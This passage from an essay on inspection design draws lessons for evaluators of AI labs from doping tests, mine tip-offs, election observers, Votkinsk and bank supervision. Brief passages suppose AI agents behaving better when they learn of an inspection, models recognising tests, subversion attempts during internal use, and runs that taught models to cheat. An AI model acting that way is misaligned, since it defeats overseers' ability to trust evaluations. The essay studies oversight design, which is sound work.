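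UK Anti-Doping planned tests in Russia from February 2016 to July 2017 and hired Swedish and German firms to collect the samples (UK Anti-Doping, 2019). It kept its plans in a database that Russian agency staff could not see, so the staff learned about a test only from the paperwork afterwards. This removed the most obvious way for athletes to be warned, but they had other ways to avoid a surprise test. WADA's *Update on the status of Russia testing* (2016) gives several examples.

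One weightlifter said testers could find him at a training centre for an hour each day, but he lived 45 minutes away and relied on the centre's staff to tell him when testers arrived. Two cyclists had not been seen for over a year at the addresses they had given. At a boxing camp, officials took an hour to hand over a list of the athletes present. Another athlete left the stadium in the middle of her race, and testers couldn't find her.

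Some athletes gave addresses in Russia's closed cities, which outsiders need special permission to enter, usually because of military work there. Applying for permission to visit could alert the athlete. WADA had reports that some athletes named these cities without being there, to discourage testers. UK Anti-Doping says very few athletes lived and trained in the 44 closed cities. When testers did go, armed security agents threatened to expel them from the country. Testers eventually got passes that lasted a year, so they no longer had to apply before each visit.

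Counting the tests that never took place can greatly overstate obstruction. Between February and late May 2016, UK Anti-Doping completed 455 tests, while 736 requests were refused by the collection firms or cancelled. In 669 of those 736 cases, the firms lacked capacity, as fewer than 30 officers were available for the whole country. Over the full 17 months, 4,790 tests were completed and 2,571 were cancelled, with 89% of the cancellations due to lack of capacity.

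A better measure of evasion is the 73 attempts in those first months that produced no sample, for example because the athlete wasn't there, though some of those absences may have been innocent. The Russian agency also paid the collection firms late, which sharply reduced testing for about five weeks. Whether or not anyone intended it, the late payment kept far more athletes from being tested that month than barring testers from a city could have.

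The main rule against evasion is whereabouts filing. Leading athletes must say in advance where they will be each day and name an hour and place at which testers can find them. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months count as a doping violation. UK Anti-Doping recorded 240 such failures in Russia. It also required a second group of athletes to file their whereabouts without naming an hour, so that testers could at least look for them.

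The rule still leaves a loophole, because an athlete who answers the door and refuses the test faces a long ban at once, while one who doesn't answer gets only a first warning. Someone who has just taken a drug can therefore hide once or twice a year without being banned. Anti-doping agencies partly make up for this with the athlete biological passport, a record of blood values over several years. It can reveal the effects of doping long after the drug has left the body, so a single missed test matters less.

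### Radio warnings in coal mines

An inspector may need half an hour or more to travel from the gate of an underground coal mine to where people are working, but a radio warning can reach them in seconds. American mine safety law therefore forbids anyone to give advance notice of an inspection.

At Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, the security chief, Hughie Elbert Stover, had guards announce by radio that inspectors had arrived, prosecutors said in a statement quoted by Security Magazine. The superintendent, Gary May, admitted using code phrases to pass on such warnings, falsifying a record book, and altering the ventilation before inspectors could get underground. With a few minutes' notice, miners could also spread rock dust, which makes coal dust less likely to ignite. In April 2010 an explosion at the mine killed 29 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Upper Big Branch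 mine disaster* reports that investigators blamed poor airflow and a build-up of coal dust, among other causes, and that these were among the violations May had concealed.

The law firm Huddleston Bolen (2013) notes that the maximum penalty for a tip-off is a $1,000 fine, six months in prison, or both. If an inspector would otherwise shut part of a mine at a cost of $100,000, the company would gain from the tip-off even if it paid the fine every time. The prison term might deter the guard who radios the warning, but the guard is usually following orders.

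Prosecutors used more serious charges instead. Stover got three years for lying to investigators and trying to have a guard dispose of company documents, as ISHN's *Former Massey security director sentenced to three years in UBB case* reported. May got 21 months for conspiracy, and David Hughart, a more senior Massey executive, got 42 months. Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive, served a year for conspiring to break mine safety rules. The guards had routinely written down the illegal warnings in their logs, which helped the prosecutors, according to the West Virginia Record's *Conviction of former Montcoal security chief affirmed by Fourth Circuit*.

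These cases took years, and 29 people had died before the first one began. The cases also didn't end the practice. *Advance notification of federal mine inspectors still a serious problem*, published in March 2012 by the federal mine regulator, MSHA, described three recent tip-offs at other mines. In one, a truck driver used a citizens band radio to warn a mine that inspectors were coming. The inspectors still found 14 violations, so a warning doesn't hide everything. The head of MSHA said the penalties did not seem to be enough of a deterrent.

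A more practical measure is for inspectors to take control of the phones and radios as soon as they arrive, as the regulator has done on some inspections. This only works if no warning has already gone out. Mining Monthly also cited reports that the regulator's own staff had tipped off Upper Big Branch. The legal ban covers inspectors too, and an inspectorate can reduce the risk by telling its staff where they are going as late as possible.

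### What needs surprise at an AI lab

Much of the evidence at an AI lab can change even faster than conditions in a kitchen or a coal mine. This table gives rough estimates of how long a company would need to alter each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Time needed to change it | What inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy a model, and which agents the company monitors | Minutes | Surprise checks and an automatic history of changes |
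| Logs of what AI agents did | Minutes | Automatic copies, made before anyone arrives |
| How staff respond to an alarm | Hours, for a briefing | Unannounced drills |
| Saved copies of a model | Hours | A rule on how long to keep them |
| A large training run | Minutes to pause, weeks to repeat | Continuous records of chip and power use |
| The chips in a data centre | Weeks or months | A scheduled visit |

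Suppose an evaluator asks at 2:00 for a list of agents running without monitoring. An engineer turns on the missing monitors at 2:05, and at 2:30 the evaluator receives a truthful but empty list. Arriving unannounced won't help much here, because the company is warned when the evaluator asks for the list. But if the system records every change to its settings, and the company can't edit that record, the evaluator can see the change made at 2:05.

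Evidence can also disappear without bad intent. If a company deletes its agents' logs after 30 days and inspectors come every 90 days, two thirds of the logs will be gone before the inspectors arrive. The mandate should therefore set a minimum period for keeping logs, settings and saved models, and require the company to suspend deletion as soon as an inspector asks about an incident. Storing a copy outside the control of the team under inspection would be safer still.

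Surprise is most useful for finding out what people actually do. A company can write an excellent procedure for night-time alarms and, if a test is scheduled, brief everyone the day before. An evaluator who triggers a harmless alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday can see whether anybody responds. The night shift shouldn't know about the drill in advance, but a few senior people would have to, so that nobody shuts down a real system in a panic.

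Announced visits are good enough for checking large physical things. A company can't move 20,000 chips out of a data centre overnight without leaving obvious traces, and a day's notice lets it arrange safe access. But counting the chips doesn't show what they were used for before the visit. A company can pause or relabel a training run in minutes, so inspectors need records from the whole period under inspection, including electricity use, which the power supplier also measures.

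The evaluators' access should work like the Russian city passes. The company would approve their accounts and badges once, and they could then look at any covered system without asking each time. If something needs separate permission, the contract could give the company an hour to grant it and treat silence as a refusal. The contract could also forbid staff from telling colleagues what the evaluators are looking at. That ban should cover messages that AI agents can read, since a model that learns of an inspection might behave better until it is over.

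### Whether residents make surprise unnecessary

Resident inspectors are on site every day, so nobody can radio ahead to warn that they have arrived. They can also reach evidence sooner. Under the Additional Protocol, nuclear inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice of a visit, but the notice can be two hours or less when they are already on the site and ask to see another building there.

But people soon learn a resident's habits. If an evaluator always reviews the logs on Monday morning and goes home at six, staff know when nobody is looking. UNSCOM had resident monitors in Baghdad from 1994 and cameras at many sites, but found that it still needed surprise inspections. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) reported that Iraq worked out when and where inspectors were likely to come, and so could often avoid the risk of discovery. UNSCOM called these safe periods "sanctuaries in time". AI companies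 that invite evaluators in are much less hostile than Iraq was, but a team behind schedule could exploit an evaluator's predictable routine without direction from company leaders.

American regulations require nuclear power plants to give resident inspectors immediate access and forbid plant staff from announcing an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to. These inspectors also do some inspections at night and on weekends.

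AI evaluators could copy both practices at almost no cost. They could also adopt the team visits used in Las Vegas. A few times a year, another dozen evaluators could join them for a day, without notice, and ask several of the lab's teams the same questions at the same time. If they questioned one team at a time, word would spread after the first.

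## Deciding where to look

Inspectors who arrive without warning still can't examine everything. An AI lab may run thousands of computing jobs in a month, and a country may have tens of thousands of polling stations. Inspectors therefore check a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Those conclusions will be wrong if inspectors often fail to recognise violations they look at (low sensitivity), or if violations move to where inspectors are absent instead of stopping (displacement).

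### How many items to check

Suppose a company ran 1,000 jobs on its chips last month and five of them broke a rule. An inspector checks jobs at random and will accept a 5% chance of missing all five. Nuclear inspectors, who have to decide how many containers of material to measure, use an approximate rule for this:

*n* = *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*d*</sup>)

Here *N* is the number of items, *d* is the number of violations among them, β is the accepted chance of missing every violation, and *n* is the number of items to check. The chance of missing a given violation is about 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance of missing all *d* is about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the rule.

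In the example, 0.05<sup>1/5</sup> is about 0.55, so the inspector has to check 1,000 × 0.45, or about 450 jobs. Common violations take far fewer checks to find. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| Violations among 1,000 jobs | Checks needed if inspectors recognise every violation | Checks needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | Impossible (checking every job gives 50%) |
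| 5 | 450 | 900 |
| 20 | 140 | 280 |
| 50 | 60 | 120 |

Inspectors who recognise only half of the violations they see need a sample twice as large. If they recognise 40%, no sample is large enough to give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of five violations. Even if they check all 1,000 jobs, they have a 60% chance of missing each violation, so their chance of finding at least one is about 92% (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>).

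Even that figure assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent. Suppose the company disguised all five jobs with the same trick, and the inspectors have a 40% chance of knowing it. Then their chance of finding anything is only 40%, even if they check every job. To raise that chance, they would need a better method of checking.

An inspector doesn't know *d* in advance and has to decide how many violations would matter. If a forbidden training run would need at least 50 jobs, 60 checks are enough. If an engineer could fit it into one job, the inspector has to check nearly all of them. A rule about large training runs therefore takes far fewer checks to enforce than a rule about a single forbidden experiment.

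Inspectors can also save work by focusing on the jobs most likely to involve violations. If only 200 of the 1,000 jobs are big enough to matter, and all five violations are among those, about 90 checks are enough. But if a company learns that inspectors ignore small jobs, it can split a big job into small ones, so inspectors should still check some small jobs at random.

### What doping tests miss

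Around 1% of the samples that anti-doping laboratories analyse each year contain a banned substance. Surveys suggest that far more elite athletes dope.

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) reports a survey of 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and that year's Pan-Arab Games. A birthday known only to the athlete determined whether they answered a harmless question or one about doping in the past year. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" referred to, so athletes could answer honestly, but the researchers could still estimate how many had doped. For example, suppose 600 of 900 athletes get the doping question and 300 get a harmless question that half would answer with a yes. If there are 390 yeses, about 150 come from the harmless question. The other 240 come from the 600 athletes asked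 about doping, so about 40% of them doped.

The survey estimated that 44% of the athletes at the World Championships and 57% of those at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Only 0.5% and 3.6% of the tests at the two events were positive.

These survey estimates may be much too high. *Hidden Figures* (Petróczi and colleagues, 2022) reports estimates from a different anonymous method used at the same events, which put doping at 21% for the World Championships and 11% for the Pan-Arab Games, with wide margins of error. The two methods also gave opposite results for which event had more doping. Still, the lower estimate for the World Championships is about forty times the share of positive tests.

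The laboratories may have made no mistakes. The surveys asked about a whole year, and an athlete who doped in training may have stopped weeks before a championship, so even an accurate test that comes back clean is weak evidence about the year.

More tests of the same kind would help less than one might expect. If each test had an independent 1 in 40 chance of catching an athlete who dopes, ten tests would catch about 22% of them. In practice the chances aren't independent, because an athlete who knows how to time a dose can pass all ten. AI evaluators likewise learn little from 10,000 clean results if the model recognises their test.

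### Whether election observers stop fraud or move it

Elections provide some of the best evidence on displacement. Researchers can send observers to randomly chosen polling stations and compare the official results with those from stations without observers. Any large difference is probably due to the observers. This comparison measures the effect of the observers' presence, not the honesty of their published verdicts, which politics can soften.

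Armenia's 2003 presidential election came close to a randomized experiment on the effect of observers. According to Hyde's *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011), OSCE staff gave each team of observers a list of polling stations, and the staff knew little about the stations except their locations. Observers visited about 42% of Armenia's roughly 1,760 stations in the first round. President Robert Kocharian, whose government was behind most of the fraud, averaged 54.2% of the vote at the stations they didn't visit and 5.9 points less at those they did. In the runoff two weeks later, the difference was 2 points.

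In the runoff, Kocharian's share was also 4 points lower at stations that observers had visited only in the first round than at stations they never visited. Hyde infers that officials who had seen observers once expected them again and cheated less. Kocharian may instead have been less popular at those stations. Observers covered 70% of the stations in the capital, Yerevan, but only 26% in the northern region of Shirak. When Hyde allowed for whether a station was urban or near Nagorno-Karabakh, where Kocharian came from, the first-round difference shrank only slightly, to 5.5 points. So his popularity probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

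During Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011, Rubin Enikolopov and colleagues randomly assigned independent observers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations. In an abstract reproduced by the blog Election Updates, they estimate that the true vote share of the ruling party, United Russia, was at least 11 percentage points below the official count, or about 36% instead of 47%. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013), the party would have lost its majority in parliament if its nationwide share had been 5 points lower. But fraud in Moscow may not have been typical of the whole country.

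A second experiment in the same election found much smaller effects. *Election observer effects* (Buzin, Brondum and Robertson, 2016) reports that 768 observers, randomly assigned to polling stations in 21 Russian cities, only slightly affected turnout and the ruling party's vote. Both results could be right. Some of those cities may have had less fraud than Moscow, or officials there may have changed the totals after the count left the polling station, where an observer couldn't stop them. Officials may also have taken less notice of these observers. Buzin and colleagues conclude that researchers need to study when observers make a difference.

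None of these experiments tracked whether fraud moved to other stations, but two others, in Ghana, did. In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Ichino and Schündeln studied voter registration in 2008, when party agents could bring in people who weren't entitled to register. They first chose constituencies at random to receive observers, and then chose areas within those constituencies. The number of registered voters rose about one-sixth less in areas with observers than in other areas of the same constituencies. But some of the registrations that observers deterred seem to have moved to nearby centres.

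In *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, Asunka and colleagues studied Ghana's 2012 general election, varying the share of polling stations with observers from 30% in some constituencies to 80% in others. Observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. In areas that one party dominated, activists moved fraud to stations without observers. In competitive areas they moved violence instead, which takes less local organisation than fraud.

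Displacement also makes it harder to measure how well observers work. Suppose a party plans 100 fake votes at each of two stations. When an observer arrives at one, the party moves 60 of that station's fake votes to the other and gives up on the remaining 40. A researcher then finds no fake votes at the first station and 160 at the second. Comparing the two, the researcher would conclude that the observer prevented 160 fake votes, when the total fell by only 40.

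Displaced fraud can't explain much of the Moscow result. Observers were at only 5% of the stations, so even if all the fraud they prevented had moved elsewhere, it would have raised the ruling party's share at the other stations by only about 0.6 points. It could explain the Armenian result, because observers covered so many stations there. If fraud worth 3.4 points of Kocharian's vote at observed stations had moved to the others, it would have raised his share at those by about 2.5 points, producing the whole 5.9-point difference without any reduction in total fraud.

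Whether observers prevented fraud or only moved it elsewhere affects Hyde's suggestion that they may have forced the runoff. Kocharian officially won 49.48% in the first round and needed more than 50%. If observers prevented fraud without moving it, they lowered his national share by around 2.5 points, more than enough to deny him an outright win, but if the fraud only moved, they didn't lower his share at all.

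Fraud can also change form. The *2012 Parliamentary Election Report*, on a later Armenian election, says that bribery and intimidation outside polling stations increased to make up for a fall in ballot stuffing inside them. The claim rests partly on eyewitness accounts, so it is weaker evidence than the Ghanaian experiments, but one would expect such a shift if observers watch only the ballot box.

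A difference in the vote between places with and without observers doesn't always mean fraud, either. In Indonesia's 2004 presidential runoff, Hyde helped the Carter Center assign observers to villages at random, although the observers reached fewer than a quarter of their assigned villages. Few people expected fraud on election day, yet the incumbent, who lost, did better in the villages assigned to observers. Hyde thinks officials there followed the rules more closely.

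Except for the experiment by Buzin and colleagues, these studies found that observers clearly affected what happened at the places they visited. The Ghanaian results suggest that observers should also check nearby places. At an AI lab, an evaluator who sees one team stop running unmonitored agents should find out whether another team has started.

### Guarding the exit at Votkinsk

Inspectors don't need to sample if every violation has to pass through one place. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of Soviet and American missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, went on making a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, which had a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. The United States needed to know that no banned missiles were coming out, and the Soviet Union didn't want Americans walking around the factory.

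The solution was to watch the factory gate. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside the site for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could ignore any vehicle too small to hold the banned missile, and later had an X-ray machine that could check part of a missile without opening its container.

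The arrangement dealt with both problems that spoil a sample. The inspectors checked everything of the relevant size, and a missile is hard to overlook. But they could not have detected a second factory somewhere else. Both countries relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence for that, and some treaties protected this kind of surveillance. In their data on arms control agreements, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interfering with it and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties.

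Such a gate is harder to find at an AI lab, because a trained model is a file that can leave through a network cable. But inspectors could limit how fast data moves through the cable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, since text takes up little space, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run spread over many such groups, because the groups would have to constantly exchange far more data. Inspectors would need physical access to check the connections but wouldn't have to read any code.

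Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. It would be much less useful against theft, because a thief could copy a one-terabyte model over a connection of one megabyte per second in less than twelve days.

### People or instruments

Two proposals for an AI treaty disagree about whether people or instruments should do most of the looking.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers in August 2026, proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything. They could also question staff, examine equipment, and use AI agents to search for possible violations. The commentary argues that this would be enough to enforce quite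 detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, without waiting years for tamper-proof monitoring technology.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University would put continuous monitoring first. Their proposed network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any records companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit when something looked odd or a state requested it, and would routinely visit the most important sites.

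The Uppsala group points out that inspectors from international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to check each other. This shows what treaty bodies have chosen to do, but not that remote monitoring catches more violations. There is no direct evidence for whole-lab inspection either, because nobody has tried it. AI Frontiers relies mainly on comparisons with nuclear plants, banks, and the Soviet and American inspectors who counted each other's warheads, which are much easier to count than forbidden experiments.

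Instruments and people are also good at different things. A meter can show that a data centre is using a lot of power, but not whether it is training a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that this makes AI harder to inspect than chemical weapons. A person who can read the code and question the engineers is much more likely to find out what is being trained, but can't watch every data centre in a country.

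AI Frontiers is probably right that an unauthorised training run on thousands of chips would be hard to hide from people with full access to the data centre. I expect more trouble with its detailed rules. Inspectors would have to judge whether a job was forbidden research or permitted safety work, and they would rely on monitoring systems that the companies already operate. METR's staff found weaknesses in two companies' systems within weeks, and a government that wanted to cheat would have far more time and money. There are also serious objections about trade secrets.

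### Computing power that nobody has declared

Full access to a lab's declared data centres is little help if the forbidden work happens elsewhere, as it did in Iraq before 1991. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared computing follows the rules, and they have to establish that there is no undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres.

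The two proposals largely agree about hidden data centres. AI Frontiers would require the main chip producers to hand over detailed production and sales records. It would compare these with the chips at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution. This is very close to Uppsala's continuous monitoring. Whole-lab inspection therefore depends on monitoring to deal with hidden sites, and inspectors are still needed to find out what known sites are doing.

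Scher and Thiergart also prefer to track chips rather than hunt for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, whereas data centres can be almost anywhere, and several small ones can increasingly work together on one training run. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there.

But the count has to be very accurate. Suppose sales records show that a country has bought ten million advanced chips, and inspectors find 9.8 million. The missing 2% is 200,000 chips. They might have broken, be in transit or have gone to another country, but some might also be in a secret project.

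A secret project could be much smaller than that. Suppose it has 20,000 chips that can each do 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and that run at 40% of that speed. In 90 days they would do about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is above the training threshold in ARI's plan. They would be only 0.2% of the country's chips. The project would need about 30 megawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling, so from above it could pass for an ordinary data centre. If it were split among four sites, each would need only 7.5 megawatts.

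AI Frontiers expects chip tracking to make hidden projects difficult, which is probably true of very large ones. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to other methods, and say that monitoring devices built into or attached to chips can probably be evaded until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

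Inspectors inside the known labs could help find a hidden one. A secret project would need experienced engineers, and inspectors might notice that several had stopped coming to work. They might also find a model much better than the recorded training could explain, or code that someone had written but never run on a declared machine. These signs would help inspectors decide where to look next, but they wouldn't prove a violation.

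Undeclared computing should be a smaller problem when a government inspects a domestic company. The company buys or rents its chips from a few suppliers, and inspectors can compare those contracts with its electricity bills and job records. To keep a data centre off those records, the company would have to mislead its accountants as well as its inspectors. For the evaluators now inside AI labs, the more immediate problem is computing that the company acknowledges but hasn't agreed to let them examine.

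### What OpenAI's assessors can examine

OpenAI negotiated a separate scope with each of its four assessors. The table combines OpenAI's description, as quoted by Mowshowitz, with details from Transluce and NPR.

| Assessor | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records | Only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
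| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and behaviour they flagged | Free discussion only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| Transluce | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further access |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to help monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

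If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. But an employee with a complaint may not want the company to know about the conversation. Sydney Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn about problems nobody thought to mention.

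Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That seems accurate, if incomplete. Transluce, for example, can read models' raw reasoning and will examine at least one model OpenAI uses only internally.

METR's scope is narrow, but the largest run is a reasonable place to start looking for serious misbehaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample its transcripts, so it isn't limited to the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

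But OpenAI and METR agreed on the run in advance, so it isn't a random sample of OpenAI's training. Suppose a company has made 40 training runs, and ten of them taught models to cheat. A randomly chosen run would have a 25% chance of being one of the ten. If the company proposes the run, the chance could be anything, and inspectors can infer little about the other 39 from a clean result. Even if nobody means to deceive METR, a team in a hurry might try a questionable training method in a smaller run instead, because nobody from outside will ask about it.

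### What a narrow assessment can't establish

Apollo has set itself a harder task, because one of the four claims it will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Suppose OpenAI's staff and agents have used models in a million sessions, five of which included an attempt at subversion. By the sampling rule, Apollo would have to check about 450,000 random sessions for a 95% chance of finding even one attempt, assuming it recognised every attempt it saw. Six people can't do that in four months without software to narrow the search, and the result would then depend on what the software missed. It would be much harder for Apollo to show that there were no attempts than to report that it found none.

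Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) studied whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had ten working days of access to test the model's capabilities and used five tasks. It states clearly in its summary that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. Someone who heard only that METR had evaluated the model before release might easily assume that it had done both.

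OpenAI's assessors have some freedom to disclose the limits of their work. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or refused and how this affected Transluce's conclusions. Apollo Research can also explain the conditions and limitations of its work. These rights are valuable, but readers also need numbers. For example, an assessor could report that it examined one of 40 training runs, that the company chose the run, that it read a random sample of 2,000 of the run's three million transcripts, and that the same method had caught 46 of 50 planted violations.

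Assessors could also ask for a better sample next time. The company would give them a complete list of its training runs, with the size and purpose of each, and could not change the list afterwards. The assessors would examine the largest run and two others drawn at random. Until the draw, no team would know whether they were going to examine its run.

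## Keeping resident inspectors independent

A random sample helps most when inspectors don't know a company well, so residents need it less as they learn where to look. Anthropic wants its arrangement with METR to close the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about the company's systems. Much of that understanding has to come from employees, who explain more to someone they like.

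Suppose a resident inspector has worked beside the same monitoring engineer for a year, and the engineer has explained dozens of confusing logs. The resident then discovers that the engineer left some agents unmonitored for a week. An inspector who didn't know the engineer would report this. The resident may ask the engineer about it first, hear a decent explanation and a promise to fix the problem, and leave it out of the report, partly out of friendship and partly because they will need the engineer's help again. A resident might also never have checked, because the last thirty checks had found no problems.

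### Why returning inspectors find less

Florida's restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced and usually go back to the same restaurants. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) analysed about 427,000 of their inspections from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 9.4 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.4 that returning inspectors reported. The gap was widest for critical violations, at 37%.

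Jin and Lee checked whether the state had produced this gap by sending new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. They looked at changes of inspector that followed a retirement or a new hire in the area, which no single restaurant could influence, and the gap remained. Inspectors also differ greatly in strictness, but after Jin and Lee allowed for that, a newcomer still found 13% to 18% more violations than an inspector making a second visit.

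Jin and Lee attribute most of this to attention. A newcomer checks every corner because she doesn't know where the problems are, while a returning inspector heads for where she found them last time. Restaurants also learn an inspector's habits, and will keep the bathrooms spotless if she always examines them but rarely takes the temperature of the food. But this second effect was small. A newcomer who was 65% stricter than her predecessor found only about 2% more critical violations than she would have if the restaurant had been expecting her, and they found no such increase for less serious violations.

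The study rules out capture by argument rather than by a direct test. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and a separate office set the amount, which averaged $861. An inspection therefore cost a restaurant about $14 in fines on average, so few owners would have bothered to bribe anyone. The argument is convincing for bribery but less so for friendliness, which costs the owner nothing and which an inspector may not notice in herself.

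The timing is better evidence against friendship as the explanation. Critical violations fell by an amount equal to about 18% of the average between an inspector's first and second visits, but by less than 1% between the second and third. Visits were about six months apart, and two people who met once six months ago are unlikely to be close.

If most of the loss of attention comes right after an inspector's first visit, replacing her after five years will recover little of it. Sending a newcomer along for a day would cost less and might recover more. But a resident who is on site every day learns much more than a restaurant inspector who visits a couple of times a year, and that knowledge may well make up for the lost attention. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for residents.

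Jin and Lee also simulated assigning inspectors at random within each district. Newcomers would then make more than 80% of visits, up from 27%, and inspectors would detect 11% to 18% more violations. They would also spend more time driving, so each would make fewer visits. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one would increase detection at least 12 times as much as random assignment would, although the strictest inspector may cite things that a sensible colleague would let go.

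Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found a similar effect of familiarity among private auditors in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). They studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international companies. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when they had less training or experience, when all their members were men, and when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

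These are correlations, so they don't prove that adding a woman to an all-male team would uncover more. A mixed team may notice more, or workers may tell a woman about abuse that they would hide from a man.

Experience had opposite effects in the two studies. In Florida, inspectors who had done no more than 30 inspections found 18% to 27% more violations than other inspectors, while inexperienced factory auditors found fewer. This may be because the work differs. A Florida inspector checks 55 listed items, which are fresh in a beginner's mind, but a factory auditor may have to recognise a forged timesheet. Inspecting an AI lab is more like auditing a factory, so the ideal visitor is probably an experienced evaluator who has never worked at that lab.

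### Bank examiners

The banking precedent that Amodei and Anthropic cite is useful partly because bank supervision has gone wrong in ways that are well documented.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its performance before the financial crisis. Staff told his team that supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that people inside the Fed were afraid to speak up. One employee said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who would ask difficult questions and encouraging them to disagree.

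Carmen Segarra was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired after the crisis. It placed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released extracts in 2014.

In one recording, a senior Fed official described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The Fed's team raised it politely with Goldman. Afterwards, a colleague suggested reassuring Goldman that the team's questions weren't necessarily a criticism, because the Fed didn't want to discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

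Segarra said her superiors had also pressed her to drop a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied wrongdoing and said it had fired her for poor performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding whose account was right.

A few extracts can't show how examiners usually behaved. But any resident inspector would recognise the colleague's worry about discouraging disclosure, which didn't require a bribe or even a friendship. The Fed's staff worried about this even though the Fed could legally demand the information. METR has no such power at Anthropic or OpenAI, so it has more reason to worry.

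*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, shows that an examiner's employer can affect a bank's rating. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so both rate the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks failed more often where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, so the federal downgrades probably reflected real problems.

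Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State examiners seem to have worried more about the local economy, and some of their agencies had fewer resources. Most of these examiners visited banks rather than being stationed there, so the study offers little evidence about whether friendship makes inspectors lenient. It does suggest that rotation has limits, because a replacement from the same state agency would have had the same employer and probably much the same leniency.

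### Nuclear residents and the hole at Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stricter rules on familiarity than most inspectorates. It has long limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. Its inspectors, their spouses and their young children may not own shares in the companies it regulates.

These rules didn't prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding in the reactor's cooling water.

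During a refuelling shutdown two years earlier, plant staff had written a report on rust-coloured deposits of boric acid on the lid. According to the commission's inspector general, inspectors at the site knew of the report but did not recognise its importance or follow it up. Congress's auditors found in 2004 that the commission had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and so had inspected it less and asked fewer questions. The plant's owner had also given the commission false information about the lid's condition.

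The residents lacked some expertise, and the whole agency had come to think the plant was well run. There is no evidence that the residents were protecting friends. Replacing them every three years instead of every seven would have made no difference if their successors knew equally little about boric acid. A corrosion specialist from another plant might have made a difference by looking at the photographs for ten minutes.

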